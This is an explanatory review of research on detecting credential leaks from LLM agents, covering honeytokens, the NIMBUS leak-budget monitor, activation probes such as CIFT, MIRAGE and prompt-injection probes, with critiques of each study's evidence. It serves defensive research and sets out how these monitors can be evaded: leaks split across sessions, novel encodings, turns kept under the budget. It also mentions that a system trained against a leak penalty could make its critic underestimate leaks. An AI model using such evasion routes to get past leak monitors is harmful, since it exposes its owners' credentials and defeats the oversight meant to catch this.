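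The more credentials an attacker takes, the more likely it is that at least one is a honeytoken. An attacker who picks two of the nine keys at random gets at least one fake 11 times in 12. In some of the attacks described earlier, the agent copied everything it could find, so it would also have copied a honeytoken planted among those credentials.

The formula fails if the attacker can tell which key is real. An agent's context might show, for example, which key a tool used in its last successful request. The attacker can then have the agent send that key, and the probability of detection falls to zero however many fakes there are. Encoding also weakens the text match. If the detector misses 90% of encoded honeytokens, the probability of detection in the example falls from 0.66 to about 0.07.

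### Counting leaked bits

A text match also fails if an attacker asks for one character of a key in each turn of a conversation. If the key is a honeytoken, an alarm on use would still go off when the attacker assembled the key and tried it, but defenders would want to detect the leak of a real key before the attacker had every character. Chauhan and Revankar's NIMBUS tries to do this by estimating how much each reply reveals and adding up the estimates.

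It tries to measure mutual information, the average number of bits that the replies reveal about the secret. An ideal monitor would calculate this for each turn, given the earlier turns, and stop the conversation before the total exceeded a budget, *B*. The right budget depends on the secret. Ten leaked bits leave a 95-bit key practically impossible to guess, but they reduce a four-digit PIN to about ten candidates.

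Nobody can calculate this quantity exactly for a large language model, so NIMBUS estimates it with a method called InfoNCE. It trains a second model, the critic, to judge how well a given secret context fits a reply. For each turn, the critic compares the real secret context with 16 decoys and divides its confidence among the 17. If *p* is the share that it gives to the real one, the turn's score in bits is

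score = log2 17 + log2 p = log2(17 × p)

If the reply contains no clue, the critic can do no better than assign the real context a probability *p* of 1/17, and the score is zero. If *p* is 1/2, the score is 3.09 bits. If *p* is 1, the score is log2 17, or about 4.09 bits. If *p* is below 1/17, because the critic assigns too much probability to the decoys, the score is negative and lowers the running total.

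No reply can score more than 4.09 bits, even if it contains a whole key, because picking the right item out of 17 takes only that much information. Adding decoys raises this limit slowly, since each extra bit requires twice as many items. To register all 95 bits of a random 16-character key, the critic would have to compare about 4 × 10^28 contexts.

NIMBUS removes suspicious parts from a reply when the total reaches 90% of the budget, and blocks the reply when the total reaches the full budget. In the main test, the budget was 10 bits.

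### The multi-turn test

Chauhan and Revankar tested NIMBUS on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each. In four to eight turns of each conversation, the attacker tried to extract a little of the secret.

| Detector | Conversations detected | Average turn of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Substring match on each reply | 0 of 50 | – |
| Honeytoken text match | 3 of 50 | Not reported |
| Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, on each turn | 6 of 50 | 18 |
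| NIMBUS, with a 10-bit budget | 45 of 50 | 9 |

The gap between NIMBUS and the other detectors is far too large to be due to chance. The 90% rate is less certain because it comes from only 50 conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. That interval applies only to attacks like those in the test. The same researchers designed the attacks and the detector, so NIMBUS could perform worse on attacks designed by others.

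The other detectors were also easy to beat because they kept no record from one turn to the next. The test lacked a more informative comparison, such as a scanner that joined all the replies in a conversation and searched the result for parts of the key. The test therefore shows that keeping a record across turns helps, but not that a learned critic is better than a simpler way to keep one.

NIMBUS caused no false blocks, but every conversation contained an attack, so this is weak evidence of how often it would interrupt an ordinary user. Chauhan and Revankar note that a smaller budget catches more leaks but may block more harmless conversations.

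Detection at turn 9 may also come after a substantial leak. The average conversation had about six attack turns, so if they were evenly spaced, two or three would have occurred by then.

### Short sessions and restarts

In the five conversations that NIMBUS missed, the attack turns came early and the conversation ended before the total reached the threshold. Because each turn's score is capped, two turns can total at most 8.2 bits, and NIMBUS takes no action below 9. An attacker who gets half of a key in each of two replies can therefore obtain the whole key without triggering any action.

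NIMBUS is only meant for slow leaks, so the prototype relies on other detectors for leaks this large. Its text match could catch a whole honeytoken in one reply, and its activation probe might detect an attempt to obtain the key before the model writes anything.

But the total resets to zero in each new conversation, so an attacker can split a slow leak into several short ones. For example, they could extract a 16-character key over eight conversations by leaking two characters in each, one per turn, and no conversation could score more than 8.2 bits.

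Defenders could prevent this by keeping the total across sessions, as Chauhan and Revankar suggest. One total per credential would probably be best, since an attacker may be able to open several user accounts. However, small errors would then accumulate. If harmless turns scored an average of 0.01 bits, a 10-bit budget would run out after 1,000 of them. The owner could then replace the credential and reset the total, but a busy agent might need a new credential every day.

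### A lower bound cannot certify a limit

Even a total kept across every session would not prove that less than 10 bits had leaked, because that would require an upper bound on mutual information and InfoNCE gives a lower bound. On average, its score is no higher than the true amount, and it may be far below it.

The ceiling is one reason a reply that reveals 95 bits can score only 4.09, which is consistent with the score being a lower bound. A weak critic can widen the gap. If an attacker invents an encoding that the critic does not recognise, the critic may rate the real secret as no more plausible than the decoys. The score will then be close to zero even though the recipient can decode the whole key.

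A high total is therefore better evidence than a low one. It isn't conclusive either, because the lower bound applies to the average over many replies, and the score for a single reply can be too high by chance.

Training could also make the scores less reliable. If developers penalise an agent for exceeding the budget and train the critic along with it, the system could avoid the penalty by making the critic underestimate leaks. Chauhan and Revankar prevent this by training the critic separately, so that the penalty cannot change it. This keeps the critic from getting worse but does not make its estimate an upper bound. They say a formal guarantee would require either an estimator that deliberately overestimates leaks, with a stated level of confidence, or separate software with verified rules for where secret information may flow.

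## Probes that detect access to a credential

A probe on the model's activations could raise an alarm before the first token of the reply, whereas an output scanner needs written text to check and a honeytoken alarm goes off only after a thief has tried the token. Chauhan and Revankar built such a probe, called CIFT (Causal Information Flow Tracking), as part of the same prototype as DP-HONEY and NIMBUS, and presented it at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

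### Which tokens the probe reads

A probe at a credential's own tokens usually fails to detect access to the credential. Most language models use causal masking, which lets each token draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. Suppose that an API key is in the system prompt and the user's request comes after it. The model computes the activations at the key's tokens without using the request, so a probe there would give the same score whether the user asks for a weather forecast or for the key.

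An agent sometimes reads a hostile web page before it opens a file that contains a key, rather than after. CIFT works with either order because it reads only positions that come after both the credential and the current request. In the main experiments, these positions were the final token of the prompt and the point where the model is about to choose its first output token. Some additional runs included the last four tokens of the prompt.

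### From activations to an alarm

CIFT monitors roughly the last quarter of the model's layers. In each of these layers, it first averages the activations at the *n* chosen positions:

z = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n

It then measures how far *z* is from its usual value. To establish what is usual, Chauhan and Revankar ran the model on 500 harmless prompts and recorded the average, μ, and the covariance matrix, *S*, which describes how much each entry of *z* varies and how the entries vary together. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

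distance = √((z − μ)ᵀ (S + λI)⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here *I* is the identity matrix and λ = 0.001 is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Unlike ordinary distance, this measure gives more weight to a change in an entry that rarely changes on harmless prompts.

For Qwen2.5-7B, *S* has about 6.4 million distinct values, far too many to estimate from 500 prompts. The researchers found the full matrix unstable and kept only its diagonal, which contains the variance of each entry, σᵢ². The formula then becomes

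distance = √(Σᵢ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / (σᵢ² + λ))

Suppose that *z* had only two entries, which differed from their averages by 3 and 4 and had standard deviations of 1 and 4. Ignoring λ, the distance would be √(9/1 + 16/16), or about 3.2. The first entry contributes nine times as much to the sum as the second, although it is closer to its average. Because the distance uses only the diagonal, it ignores whether entries normally rise and fall together.

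Each layer produces one distance. CIFT multiplies each distance by a positive weight and feeds the eight results into a small neural network with about 9,500 parameters, which returns a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the weights and the network on labelled prompts. If the score exceeds the threshold, the software can stop the request before the model writes anything.

This design reduces nearly 29,000 numbers to eight distances, which measure how unusual the activations are but not in what way, whereas a linear probe measures movement in one particular direction. An unfamiliar kind of task could therefore produce the same eight distances as an attempt to extract a key. How often that happens depends partly on how varied the 500 harmless prompts were.

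### Why the encoding should matter less

CIFT returns its score before the model writes the credential in any form. If the activations show that the model is about to use the credential, the score should be high whether the model then writes the exact string, its Base64 form or an acrostic.

This argument doesn't guarantee that a probe will perform equally well on every encoding. An attacker who wants Base64 normally has to ask for it, and that request also affects the activations at the end of the prompt. A probe trained without such requests might score them differently, so the claim needs testing.

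The check also runs only once per reply. A model that reasons at length before it acts might decide to disclose a credential after CIFT has returned a low score. In an agent that makes many tool calls, the software could repeat the check whenever a new result enters the context window.

### Results on Qwen-7B

Chauhan and Revankar compared CIFT with four text detectors on prompts that they had not used to train the probe:

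| Detector | AUC | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact substring | 0.73 | 0.51 | 8% |
| Fuzzy matching, which tolerates small changes | 0.80 | 0.62 | 11% |
| Semantic embeddings, which compare meanings | 0.90 | 0.79 | 9% |
| LlamaGuard | 0.85 | 0.73 | 18% |
| CIFT | 0.998 | 0.990 | 1.5% |

The researchers also excluded ten evasion methods from the probe's training, including Base64, hex, ROT13, reversed text, paraphrase and fragments. The text detectors did worse on several of these, while CIFT's F1 remained stable.

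The table overstates CIFT's advantage because the text detectors read the model's reply, while CIFT reads activations that depend on the prompt. The researchers seem to have labelled each case by its prompt, and they don't report how often the model obeyed. If it refused an attack, the reply contained no credential, so a substring search would have been right not to flag it, but the test would have counted a miss. The test didn't include a classifier trained on the text of the same prompts, which would have been the most informative comparison.

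### Wording or use of the secret

In Chauhan and Revankar's test, CIFT separated harmless prompts from credential-seeking ones. But the prompts differ in other ways besides whether the model uses a secret. Credential-seeking prompts are more likely to mention keys, passwords or encodings. They also came from public benchmarks, while the harmless prompts came from a separate set, so the two groups may have differed in style and length.

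CIFT's formula doesn't refer to the credential itself, so the probe would return a score for the same request even if the context contained no secret. Testing on held-out encodings doesn't show whether the probe detects the credential or only the request, because a request to write a key in hex is still recognisably a request for a key.

Several matched comparisons could separate the two explanations:

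| Comparison | Expected if the probe detects wording | Expected if it detects use of the secret |
|---|---|---|
| The same attack with and without a credential in the context | Similar scores | A lower score without the credential |
| Harmless questions about credentials, such as how to replace an expired key | High scores | Low scores |
| Closely matched attacks that the model obeys or refuses | Similar scores | Higher scores for the attacks it obeys |

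The last comparison needs different prompts. If researchers run one prompt several times and the model sometimes obeys it, the activations before the first generated token are the same in every run, so a probe at that point cannot predict which runs will end in a leak.

Even a probe that passed all these tests would detect access to a credential rather than exfiltration, and an agent also accesses credentials for legitimate logins. This matters less in the prototype, because the tool software holds the real credentials and the only ones in the model's context are honeytokens. An agent with working keys in its context window has legitimate reasons to read them, so the probe could raise an alarm during ordinary work.

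Chauhan and Revankar tested whether the monitored layers affect what the model does. They replaced activations in the most heavily weighted layers with average values and measured the change in credential output, but they give no figures. Even a large drop would be hard to interpret unless they showed that unrelated output suffered less, since disabling late layers could disrupt almost anything the model writes. They acknowledge that the layer weights do not prove they have found a mechanism.

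### Stated limits and a bolder abstract

Chauhan and Revankar call their results controlled-lab estimates. They knew where each credential was and used that knowledge to choose which positions to read. They warn that detecting arbitrary credentials in production would need careful calibration, and they did not test whether a probe trained on one model works on another. CIFT also needs access to the model's activations.

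The tests excluded credentials in tool-call arguments. A probe that runs before the first token could in principle still flag a request that leads to such a leak, because the model has not yet chosen between a reply and a tool call. But the probe may score legitimate tool calls similarly, and the experiment provides no evidence of how well it would tell them apart from leaks.

The abstract by Chauhan and Revankar on the conference's website makes stronger claims than the paper:

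| Subject | Abstract | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Where CIFT reads activations | At the credential's positions | After the credential and the request |
| Encoded leaks | "Encoding-invariant" detection | Stable results in a controlled setting |
| Whole prototype, at 94% detection | 0.5% false positives, on 2,439 attempts | 1.8% false positives, on a held-out subset |
| Comparison with other detectors | Better trade-off than every baseline | No such claim |

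The paper is a more reliable source on the method than the abstract, because it explains why a probe at the credential's positions would fail and its combined test excludes the prompts used to train CIFT. But both give the same AUC, 0.998. Either the abstract misdescribes the method or two different methods produced the same figure, and neither text makes clear which.

No independent group appears to have replicated CIFT. Chauhan and Revankar say a replication would require public data splits, scripts and examples of failures. Some details also need clarifying. For example, a quarter of Qwen-7B's 28 layers is seven, but the paper's network takes eight inputs. The published formula would also give a typical harmless prompt a distance of about 60 on this model, but the paper plots distances below 10, so the researchers may have rescaled them.

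### Probes for injected instructions

Several groups have studied the related problem of whether activations show that an agent has just read planted instructions. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. Like CIFT, their probes read activations just before the model began its reply.

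Dong and colleagues tested each probe on applications, attack styles and system prompts that were absent from its training data. The best layer in each model reached an AUC of 0.934 to 0.979. They chose that layer by its score on the same test data, so these figures are slightly optimistic, but AUC was high across models of very different sizes.

A high AUC on this benchmark is easy to obtain. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) predicted exposure from seven numbers that describe the conversation, such as the step number and the lengths of the texts. They reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using any activations or words. The usual evaluation takes its harmless cases from other moments in attacked conversations, so attacks tend to arrive at different steps from the harmless cases and to add text.

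Kale and Vishwanath then constructed harmless cases that resembled the attacks more closely. A "clean twin" was the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" was a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They tested probes built with Dong and colleagues' method, and a second set whose training data included both kinds of case. The table gives the median share of cases that the probes flagged, across six open models, at a threshold of 0.5:

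| Case | Standard probe, familiar applications | Matched training, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin (harmless) | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike (harmless) | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without special formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

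The standard probes had learned something about the injection, since they still ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUC of 0.87 in familiar applications. At this threshold, however, they raised false alarms on most harmless text that resembled an attack. Matched training removed many of these false alarms but caused the probes to miss more plain attacks in new applications. Raising the threshold so that the standard probe flags only 1% of normal traffic also hides much of the problem, so results at a single threshold can be misleading.

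A simple word-based classifier trained on the same matched data distinguished attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the probe did. The probe did better in new applications when its threshold came from the old ones, flagging 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 38% for the word-based classifier. A similar comparison would help with CIFT, because it would show what information the activations add to the text of the prompt.

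In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on a model that operates websites from screenshots. The probe separated ordinary pages from pages with a hostile banner at an AUC of 0.998, the same as CIFT's. When they replaced the hostile words with gibberish in the same position, font and colour, the probe separated those pages from ordinary ones equally well.

The probe's AUC for ranking the hostile banner against the gibberish was only 0.489, about the same as chance. Its AUC was higher, at 0.718, when the alternative was a real but harmless command, so it may have responded partly to meaning. The uncertainty is wide because there were only 20 test runs. Still, the original score of 0.998 was not evidence that the probe detected malicious instructions. Similarly, MIRAGE's perfect score at the embedding layer fell to chance after the researchers matched the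 prompts.

These results show that a probe can separate classes almost perfectly in ordinary held-out tests without measuring the intended property. They don't show that CIFT relies on the same shortcuts, because its task and training data are different and its harmless set included legitimate tool requests. But Chauhan and Revankar's paper reports none of the three matched comparisons above.

### A signal the model may not act on

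The signal sometimes survives better controls. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, kept a command the same and varied its role. In half of the prompts the user asked the model to carry out the command, and in the other half to summarise a note that contained it. They also put some commands in quotation marks and reversed the link between quotation marks and role from training to testing, so that a probe relying on the punctuation would fail.

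The probe reached an AUC of 0.924 on Qwen2.5-7B, while a classifier based on seven surface features, including length and punctuation, scored close to chance. The activations therefore contained information about the command's role that those features did not capture. But each role had its own introductory phrases, and the surface features did not include the words themselves, so a text classifier might also have done well.

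Yu and colleagues next tested whether the model acted on this information. They took pairs of prompts that called for different tools and swapped the part of the activations that lay along the role direction. The swap never changed the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, even though the probe could already read the role there, but it changed 82% to 98% of choices at layers 18 to 22. These results are consistent with CIFT's use of late layers. They also show that a probe can be accurate at a layer without revealing what determines the model's next action.

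Dong and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3-8B carried out 47.2% of the attacks in difficult AgentDojo tasks, even though a probe could usually detect the injected text. Inserting a short caution at the start of the model's reasoning when the probe raised an alarm reduced the rate to 2.9%. A probe that detects exposure can therefore be useful even if it does not predict whether the model will follow the injected instructions.

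Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on ordinary tool use to recognise incorrect tool calls, a separate task from detecting credential access, then tested them under attack. In the worst case, on Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUC was 0.431, below chance, while a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about each token scored 0.758. The probe also scored lower in most other comparisons, but those differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Unlike CIFT, these probes were trained without attacks, so the result is better evidence that probes can fail in unfamiliar conditions than that CIFT's method would fail.

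Another approach is to label training examples by what the model does. *ARGUS* (Lu et al., 2025), a defence for models that read images, uses such labels. It is a different system from the secret scanner of the same name. It appends one answer that follows the user and another that follows the attacker, then trains a probe to tell them apart. The text that the model processes already contains the answer, so accuracy on these examples would not show that the probe can predict the model's choice in advance.

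### Closed models and attacks on the probe

Dong and colleagues fed transcripts from other agents into Qwen3-8B and applied the probe they had trained on that model's activations. It detected injections about as well as the probes trained on the agents' own activations. A developer using a model without open weights may therefore be able to run a small open model alongside it as a detector.

Qwen3-8B read the transcript but had no part in the other agent's decision, so much of the probe's signal must come from the text. The same experiment would help show what CIFT measures. If another model's activations identified credential-seeking prompts equally well, there would be little reason to think that CIFT detects the agent's own access to the secret.

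An attacker who knows about a probe may try to make the activations look harmless. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injected text repeatedly and keep the versions that fooled the agent, but the search did not try to lower the probe's score. Their probes reached AUCs of 0.999 and 0.992 against these attacks on the two models they tested. Kale and Vishwanath leave attacks designed to evade the probe to future work, and Chauhan and Revankar report no test in which an attacker optimised a prompt against CIFT.

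Companies already use probes despite these uncertainties. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. They describe a fast first filter that sends suspicious cases to a slower, more expensive check, so a false alarm triggers the second check but doesn't necessarily block the user.

### A leakage signal without activations

The work closest in purpose to CIFT concerns the leakage of system prompts and retrieved documents. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes LeakGauge, which, like CIFT, produces a score before the model replies. LeakGauge adds a fixed sentence to the end of the input, worded as the model's own statement that it will disclose the protected text. A small neural network then scores the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentence's tokens. Standard software for running models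 can output these probabilities, so the defender doesn't need the activations.

On attacks and protected texts that were both absent from training, LeakGauge reached an AUC of at least 0.944 on each of 11 models. In a separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues set each detector to allow 5% false alarms:

| Detector | What it reads | AUC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2, after further training | Text of the request | 0.927 | 85.4% |
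| PIGuard, after further training | Text of the request | 0.961 | 87.2% |
| I'vDtL, a 2025 leakage probe | Activations | 0.995 | 94.7% |
| LeakGauge | Token probabilities | 0.996 | 96.3% |

All the detectors here judge the input before the model replies, so the comparison is fairer than the one in the CIFT paper. The activation probe still beats the text classifiers, but by much less than CIFT beat its baselines. This is reasonable evidence that the model's activations can help detect requests for protected context.

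This result is weaker evidence that the probes reveal use of a secret. For system prompts, the harmless examples were ordinary factual questions, which look very different from requests to disclose a prompt. Replacing LeakGauge's sentence with an unrelated one about planning a weekend trip lowered the AUC on the hardest test by 0.178 on average. The sentence's content clearly mattered, but a substantial part of the signal probably remained without it.

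Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on one form of leakage can recognise another. They trained LeakGauge only on attempts to obtain the exact text, then tested it on attempts to obtain the meaning, for example through translation. Detection largely carried over, with an average AUC of 0.939 on new attacks and texts, compared with 0.995 when LeakGauge was trained on attempts to obtain the meaning. The result supports CIFT's reasoning about encoded leaks only indirectly, because an encoded API key, unlike a translated system prompt, has to arrive with every character intact.

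## Probes that detect encoding

Chauhan and Revankar designed CIFT to detect access to a credential, whatever form the leak takes. MIRAGE, which Revankar and colleagues presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, instead checks the model's activations for signs that it is encoding text. If different encodings produce similar activation patterns, a probe might detect an encoding that was not in its training data, including a private cipher that no scanner could decode.

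### A direction for each encoding

To look for such a trace, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts with the same layout. In one, they asked the model to answer an ordinary question, and in the other, they asked it to encode a given string and append the result. They made 100 to 200 examples for each of nine encodings, from hex and letter ciphers to acrostics and chains of synonyms, and recorded the model's activations as it replied.

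For each encoding *s*, they subtracted one average from the other:

v_s = (average *h* with encoding *s*) − (average *h* without encoding)

If *h* had only two entries and the averages were (2, 5) and (1, 3), the direction would be (1, 2).

They then compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. All the similarities were between 0.32 and 0.64. In a space with 3,584 dimensions, like that of Qwen2.5-7B, two random directions would nearly always score between −0.04 and 0.04, so the nine encodings have something in common.

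The shared part lies mostly in a subspace of at most five dimensions. This subspace accounts for only 20% to 40% of the variance between the encoding and non-encoding groups, but that is enough to tell them apart. A single dimension gives an AUC above 0.94, and five give more than 0.97.

The shared part may not represent encoding itself. Every encoding prompt told the model to transform a string and append it, but no ordinary prompt did, so the directions might reflect that instruction or any unusual constraint on the reply. None of 300 mathematics problems triggered the probe, so difficult reasoning alone does not trigger it. But in a small test, harmless constrained writing such as acrostic poetry averaged 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.81 for malicious encoding. Revankar and colleagues accept that the probe detects encoding "broadly construed".

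A further experiment tested whether the model uses the shared direction by subtracting it from the activations during generation. Correct encodings fell from ten out of ten to seven, while all six harmless replies stayed coherent. The drop could be chance, and doubling the strength of the subtraction prevented no additional encodings and spoiled four of the harmless replies. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the direction causes the encoding.

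### The burst score

MIRAGE's probe is a logistic regression that scores each token as the model generates it. Before the regression, the software normalises the activations in two steps:

1. It divides *h* by its length, so that only its direction matters. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
2. It subtracts each entry's median and divides by its interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its values. If the first entry has a median of 0.5 and an interquartile range of 0.2, then 0.6 becomes 0.5. Extreme values have little effect on this scaling.

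With both steps, the probe raised no false alarms on three sets of ordinary questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems. When the researchers removed one step, it flagged 83% to 97% of the harmless replies. They seem to have left the probe and its threshold unchanged. If so, the test shows that a probe needs the same scaling in use as in training, but a probe trained without that step might still have worked.

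The software then averages the token scores over every run of five consecutive tokens and takes the highest average, called the burst score. Suppose eight tokens score 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.60, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.05. The average of all eight is 0.26, which is below MIRAGE's threshold of 0.307. The burst score is 0.39, the average of the third to seventh tokens, so the software raises an alarm. This method can find a short encoded string in a long reply, where an average over the whole reply would dilute the string's scores.

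In this example, the alarm would go off at the sixth token, when the latest five first exceed the threshold. By then the model has written part of the encoded string, so to stop the leak completely, the software has to hold back the newest text, as a scanner does when it checks a reply while the model is still writing.

### Encodings absent from training

To test whether the probe recognises unfamiliar encodings, Revankar and colleagues trained it on eight of the nine and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each encoding. The average AUC was between 0.975 and 1.000 on eight small open models. Seven of the models scored at least 0.997. Mistral-7B had the lowest average because of three encodings that hide the string in the choice of words:

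| Encoding left out of training | AUC on Qwen-7B | AUC on Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher, hex, homophonic substitution, sentiment, word length | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Columnar transposition | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Synonym chain | 0.986 | 0.892 |
| Acrostic | 0.989 | 0.873 |
| Narrative paraphrase | 0.997 | 0.762 |

The researchers say the encodings rank in the same order of difficulty for both models, with a rank correlation of 0.957, and cite this as evidence that the subspace belongs to the task rather than to one model. The same three encodings are hardest for both models, but their order is reversed. Most of the other values are tied at 1.000, so the correlation provides little information.

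The high AUCs show that the probe learned more than the surface form of particular encodings. But the prompts for the ninth encoding had the same layout and general instruction as those for the other eight, so the probe may have detected the request to encode rather than the encoding itself. CIFT's test on unfamiliar encodings has the same limitation.

### Injected attacks and refusals

In a more realistic test, the researchers used 1,266 injected attacks based on published templates. The attacks were designed to produce eight forms of output, including Base64, ROT13, reversed text and one character per line. The harmless cases were 1,050 replies to general instructions.

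| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.942 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.969 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.640 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.928 |

The paper gives a range of 0.928 to 0.969 across four models, but only three of the four models in its detailed results fall within it. The probe scored much lower on Qwen-14B because the model refused most of the attacks, and the test counted each refusal as an attack that the probe should flag, even though the reply contained nothing encoded. Qwen-14B produced an encoded credential in only 35 cases, and the probe scored all of them above the harmless replies.

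Those 35 leaks are about 2.8% of the attacks. If the probe had scored the refusals the same as harmless replies, the AUC would have been 0.028 × 1 + 0.972 × 0.5, or about 0.51. To reach 0.640, the refusals must have outscored harmless replies about 63% of the time. The probe therefore seems to respond slightly to the attack or the refusal, even when the model encodes nothing.

The 0.640 score is a poor measure of how well the probe detects leaks from Qwen-14B, but 35 cases are too few to establish that detection is perfect. Refusals could also affect the other models' scores, depending on how often each model complied.

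Some of the reported detection rates are also inconsistent with these AUCs. Revankar and colleagues report that the probe caught 71% of attacks on Qwen-14B at a false-positive rate of 1%, which would require an AUC of at least 0.70. They report 97% for Qwen-7B at the same false-positive rate, but also say that the probe's miss rate and false-positive rate are equal at 9.7%. The detection rates may count only the attacks that the models obeyed.

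### The 81 agent attacks

The most realistic test used the researchers' five-tool agent, built on Qwen-7B, in 126 scenarios, of which 81 were attacks and 45 were harmless. The attacker asked the model to encode the credential inline in 38 of the attacks and to have a tool encode it in the other 43.

When the model delegates the encoding to a code interpreter, it may write only a short call, leaving little encoding for the burst score to detect. MIRAGE therefore also applies the probe at the last input token, before the reply begins. Revankar and colleagues call this the intent probe. An unusually low intent score triggers an alarm.

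| What happened | Attacks | Flagged by the intent score |
|---|---|---|
| The burst score caught the attack | 31 | 22 |
| The model refused | 27 | 19 |
| The model complied and the burst score missed it | 23 | 19 |
| **Total** | **81** | **60** |

The researchers report that the intent score flagged 60 attacks, including 19 of the 23 misses, and that 69 attacks were flagged by at least one score. The other two values in the last column follow from these totals because the refused attacks all had very low burst scores.

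The model refused 19 of the 69 flagged attacks. An operator may want to know about a refused attack, but there was no leak for the alarm to stop. Of the 54 attacks that the model obeyed, the burst score caught 31 (57%), and the two scores together caught 50 (93%).

The burst score wrongly flagged about 5% of the 45 harmless scenarios, or roughly two, and the intent score about 10%, or four or five. The paper gives no combined false-alarm rate for these thresholds, but it must be between about 10% and 15%. When the researchers limited the combined rate to 5%, detection fell from 85% to 76% of all 81 attacks.

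The false-positive rate could be lower in ordinary use, because 15 of the 45 harmless scenarios involved legitimate encoding. But with so few scenarios, it could also be much higher.

The paper gives conflicting explanations for the 23 attacks that the burst score missed. The main text describes them as tool-delegated attacks, which the score was not designed to detect because they contain no inline encoding. An appendix says that they were concentrated in acrostics and synonym chains, which the score had recognised almost perfectly in the controlled test on the same model.

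### Inline or tool-delegated encoding

Revankar and colleagues say the intent score distinguishes inline from tool-delegated encoding. They say the shared direction is positive at the last input token when the model is about to encode the credential itself, and negative when it is about to use a tool. They call this a "polarity flip" and support it with average scores of 0.62 and 0.11.

The intent score averaged 0.62 for the 45 harmless scenarios and 0.11 for all 81 attacks. Both averages are positive, however, and they do not compare inline with delegated encoding. The 38 inline attacks must have scored low too. If they had averaged 0.62, the average for all the attacks would have been at least 0.29, even if every delegated attack had scored zero. The results suggest that the intent score separates attacks from harmless requests, and they count against the claim that it separates inline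 from delegated encoding.

A controlled test with 40 prompts has the same problem. The main text presents it as a comparison of inline and delegated encoding, but an appendix describes the groups as 20 malicious and 20 harmless requests, all of which used tools. After the researchers matched the final tokens and the credentials, the average AUC across the decoder layers was 0.977. Differences in final tokens and credentials therefore don't fully explain the signal, but the prompts still asked for different things. A classifier trained on the prompt text might have separated the groups equally well, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

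The intent score accounts for nearly all of MIRAGE's headline result on the agent scenarios:

| Detector | AUC on 126 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Burst score alone | 0.677 |
| Intent score alone | 0.913 |
| Both, combined by logistic regression | 0.918 |

Adding the burst score gives a gain of 0.005, which is negligible given the combined figure's 95% confidence interval of 0.857 to 0.957. The burst score's low AUC is partly due to the 27 refusals. The score helps mainly at a fixed threshold, where it flagged nine attacks that the intent score missed.

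The researchers had not predicted that attacks would score low. They reversed the score after seeing this in the results, so that a low value counted as a sign of attack. To check whether they had tailored the detector to the data, they repeatedly used half of the scenarios to choose the best way to combine the scores, then tested it on the other half. The average AUC in these tests was 0.913, so the choice of combination did not inflate the result much.

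All the halves came from the same 126 scenarios, so this check does not show whether the pattern holds for other kinds of work. The researchers suggest that harmless requests score high because they involve computation. If they are right, a simple request to forward an email might score low and raise a false alarm.

### False alarms and the monitored model

The burst score's false-positive rate varies greatly with the model it monitors. Revankar and colleagues tested three models on 46 harmless tasks that involved encoding, such as explaining Base64, writing acrostic poems and using an encoding library in code:

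| Model | False-positive rate on harmless encoding tasks | AUC on held-out encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0% | 0.997 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.8% | 0.975 |
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | 1.000 |

The probe on Phi-3.5 could have a perfect AUC in one test and a 100% false-positive rate in the other because the two tests used different harmless cases. In the held-out test, the probe only had to separate encoding from ordinary answers, which it could do perfectly even if it also flagged explanations of Base64 as attempts to encode a credential.

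The researchers conclude that the false-positive rate is a property of the monitored model. They argue that harmless and malicious encoding produce activations in Phi-3.5 that are too similar for any linear probe to separate. As evidence, they plot the activations in two dimensions, where the two groups overlap for Phi-3.5 but not for Qwen-7B.

That conclusion is too strong, because groups that overlap in two dimensions may be separable in the thousands of others. The probe's training data also contained no harmless encoding tasks, so it had no opportunity to learn the distinction. A fair test would train a new probe on Phi-3.5 with such tasks among the harmless examples. Until someone does that, the 100% rate applies only to this probe on this model.

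Developers still can't assume that a probe with a low false-positive rate on one model will have a low rate on another, even if both score well in the usual tests. They need to check each model on harmless work that resembles the leaks they want to detect. Revankar and colleagues estimate that their check takes a few hours on a graphics processor.

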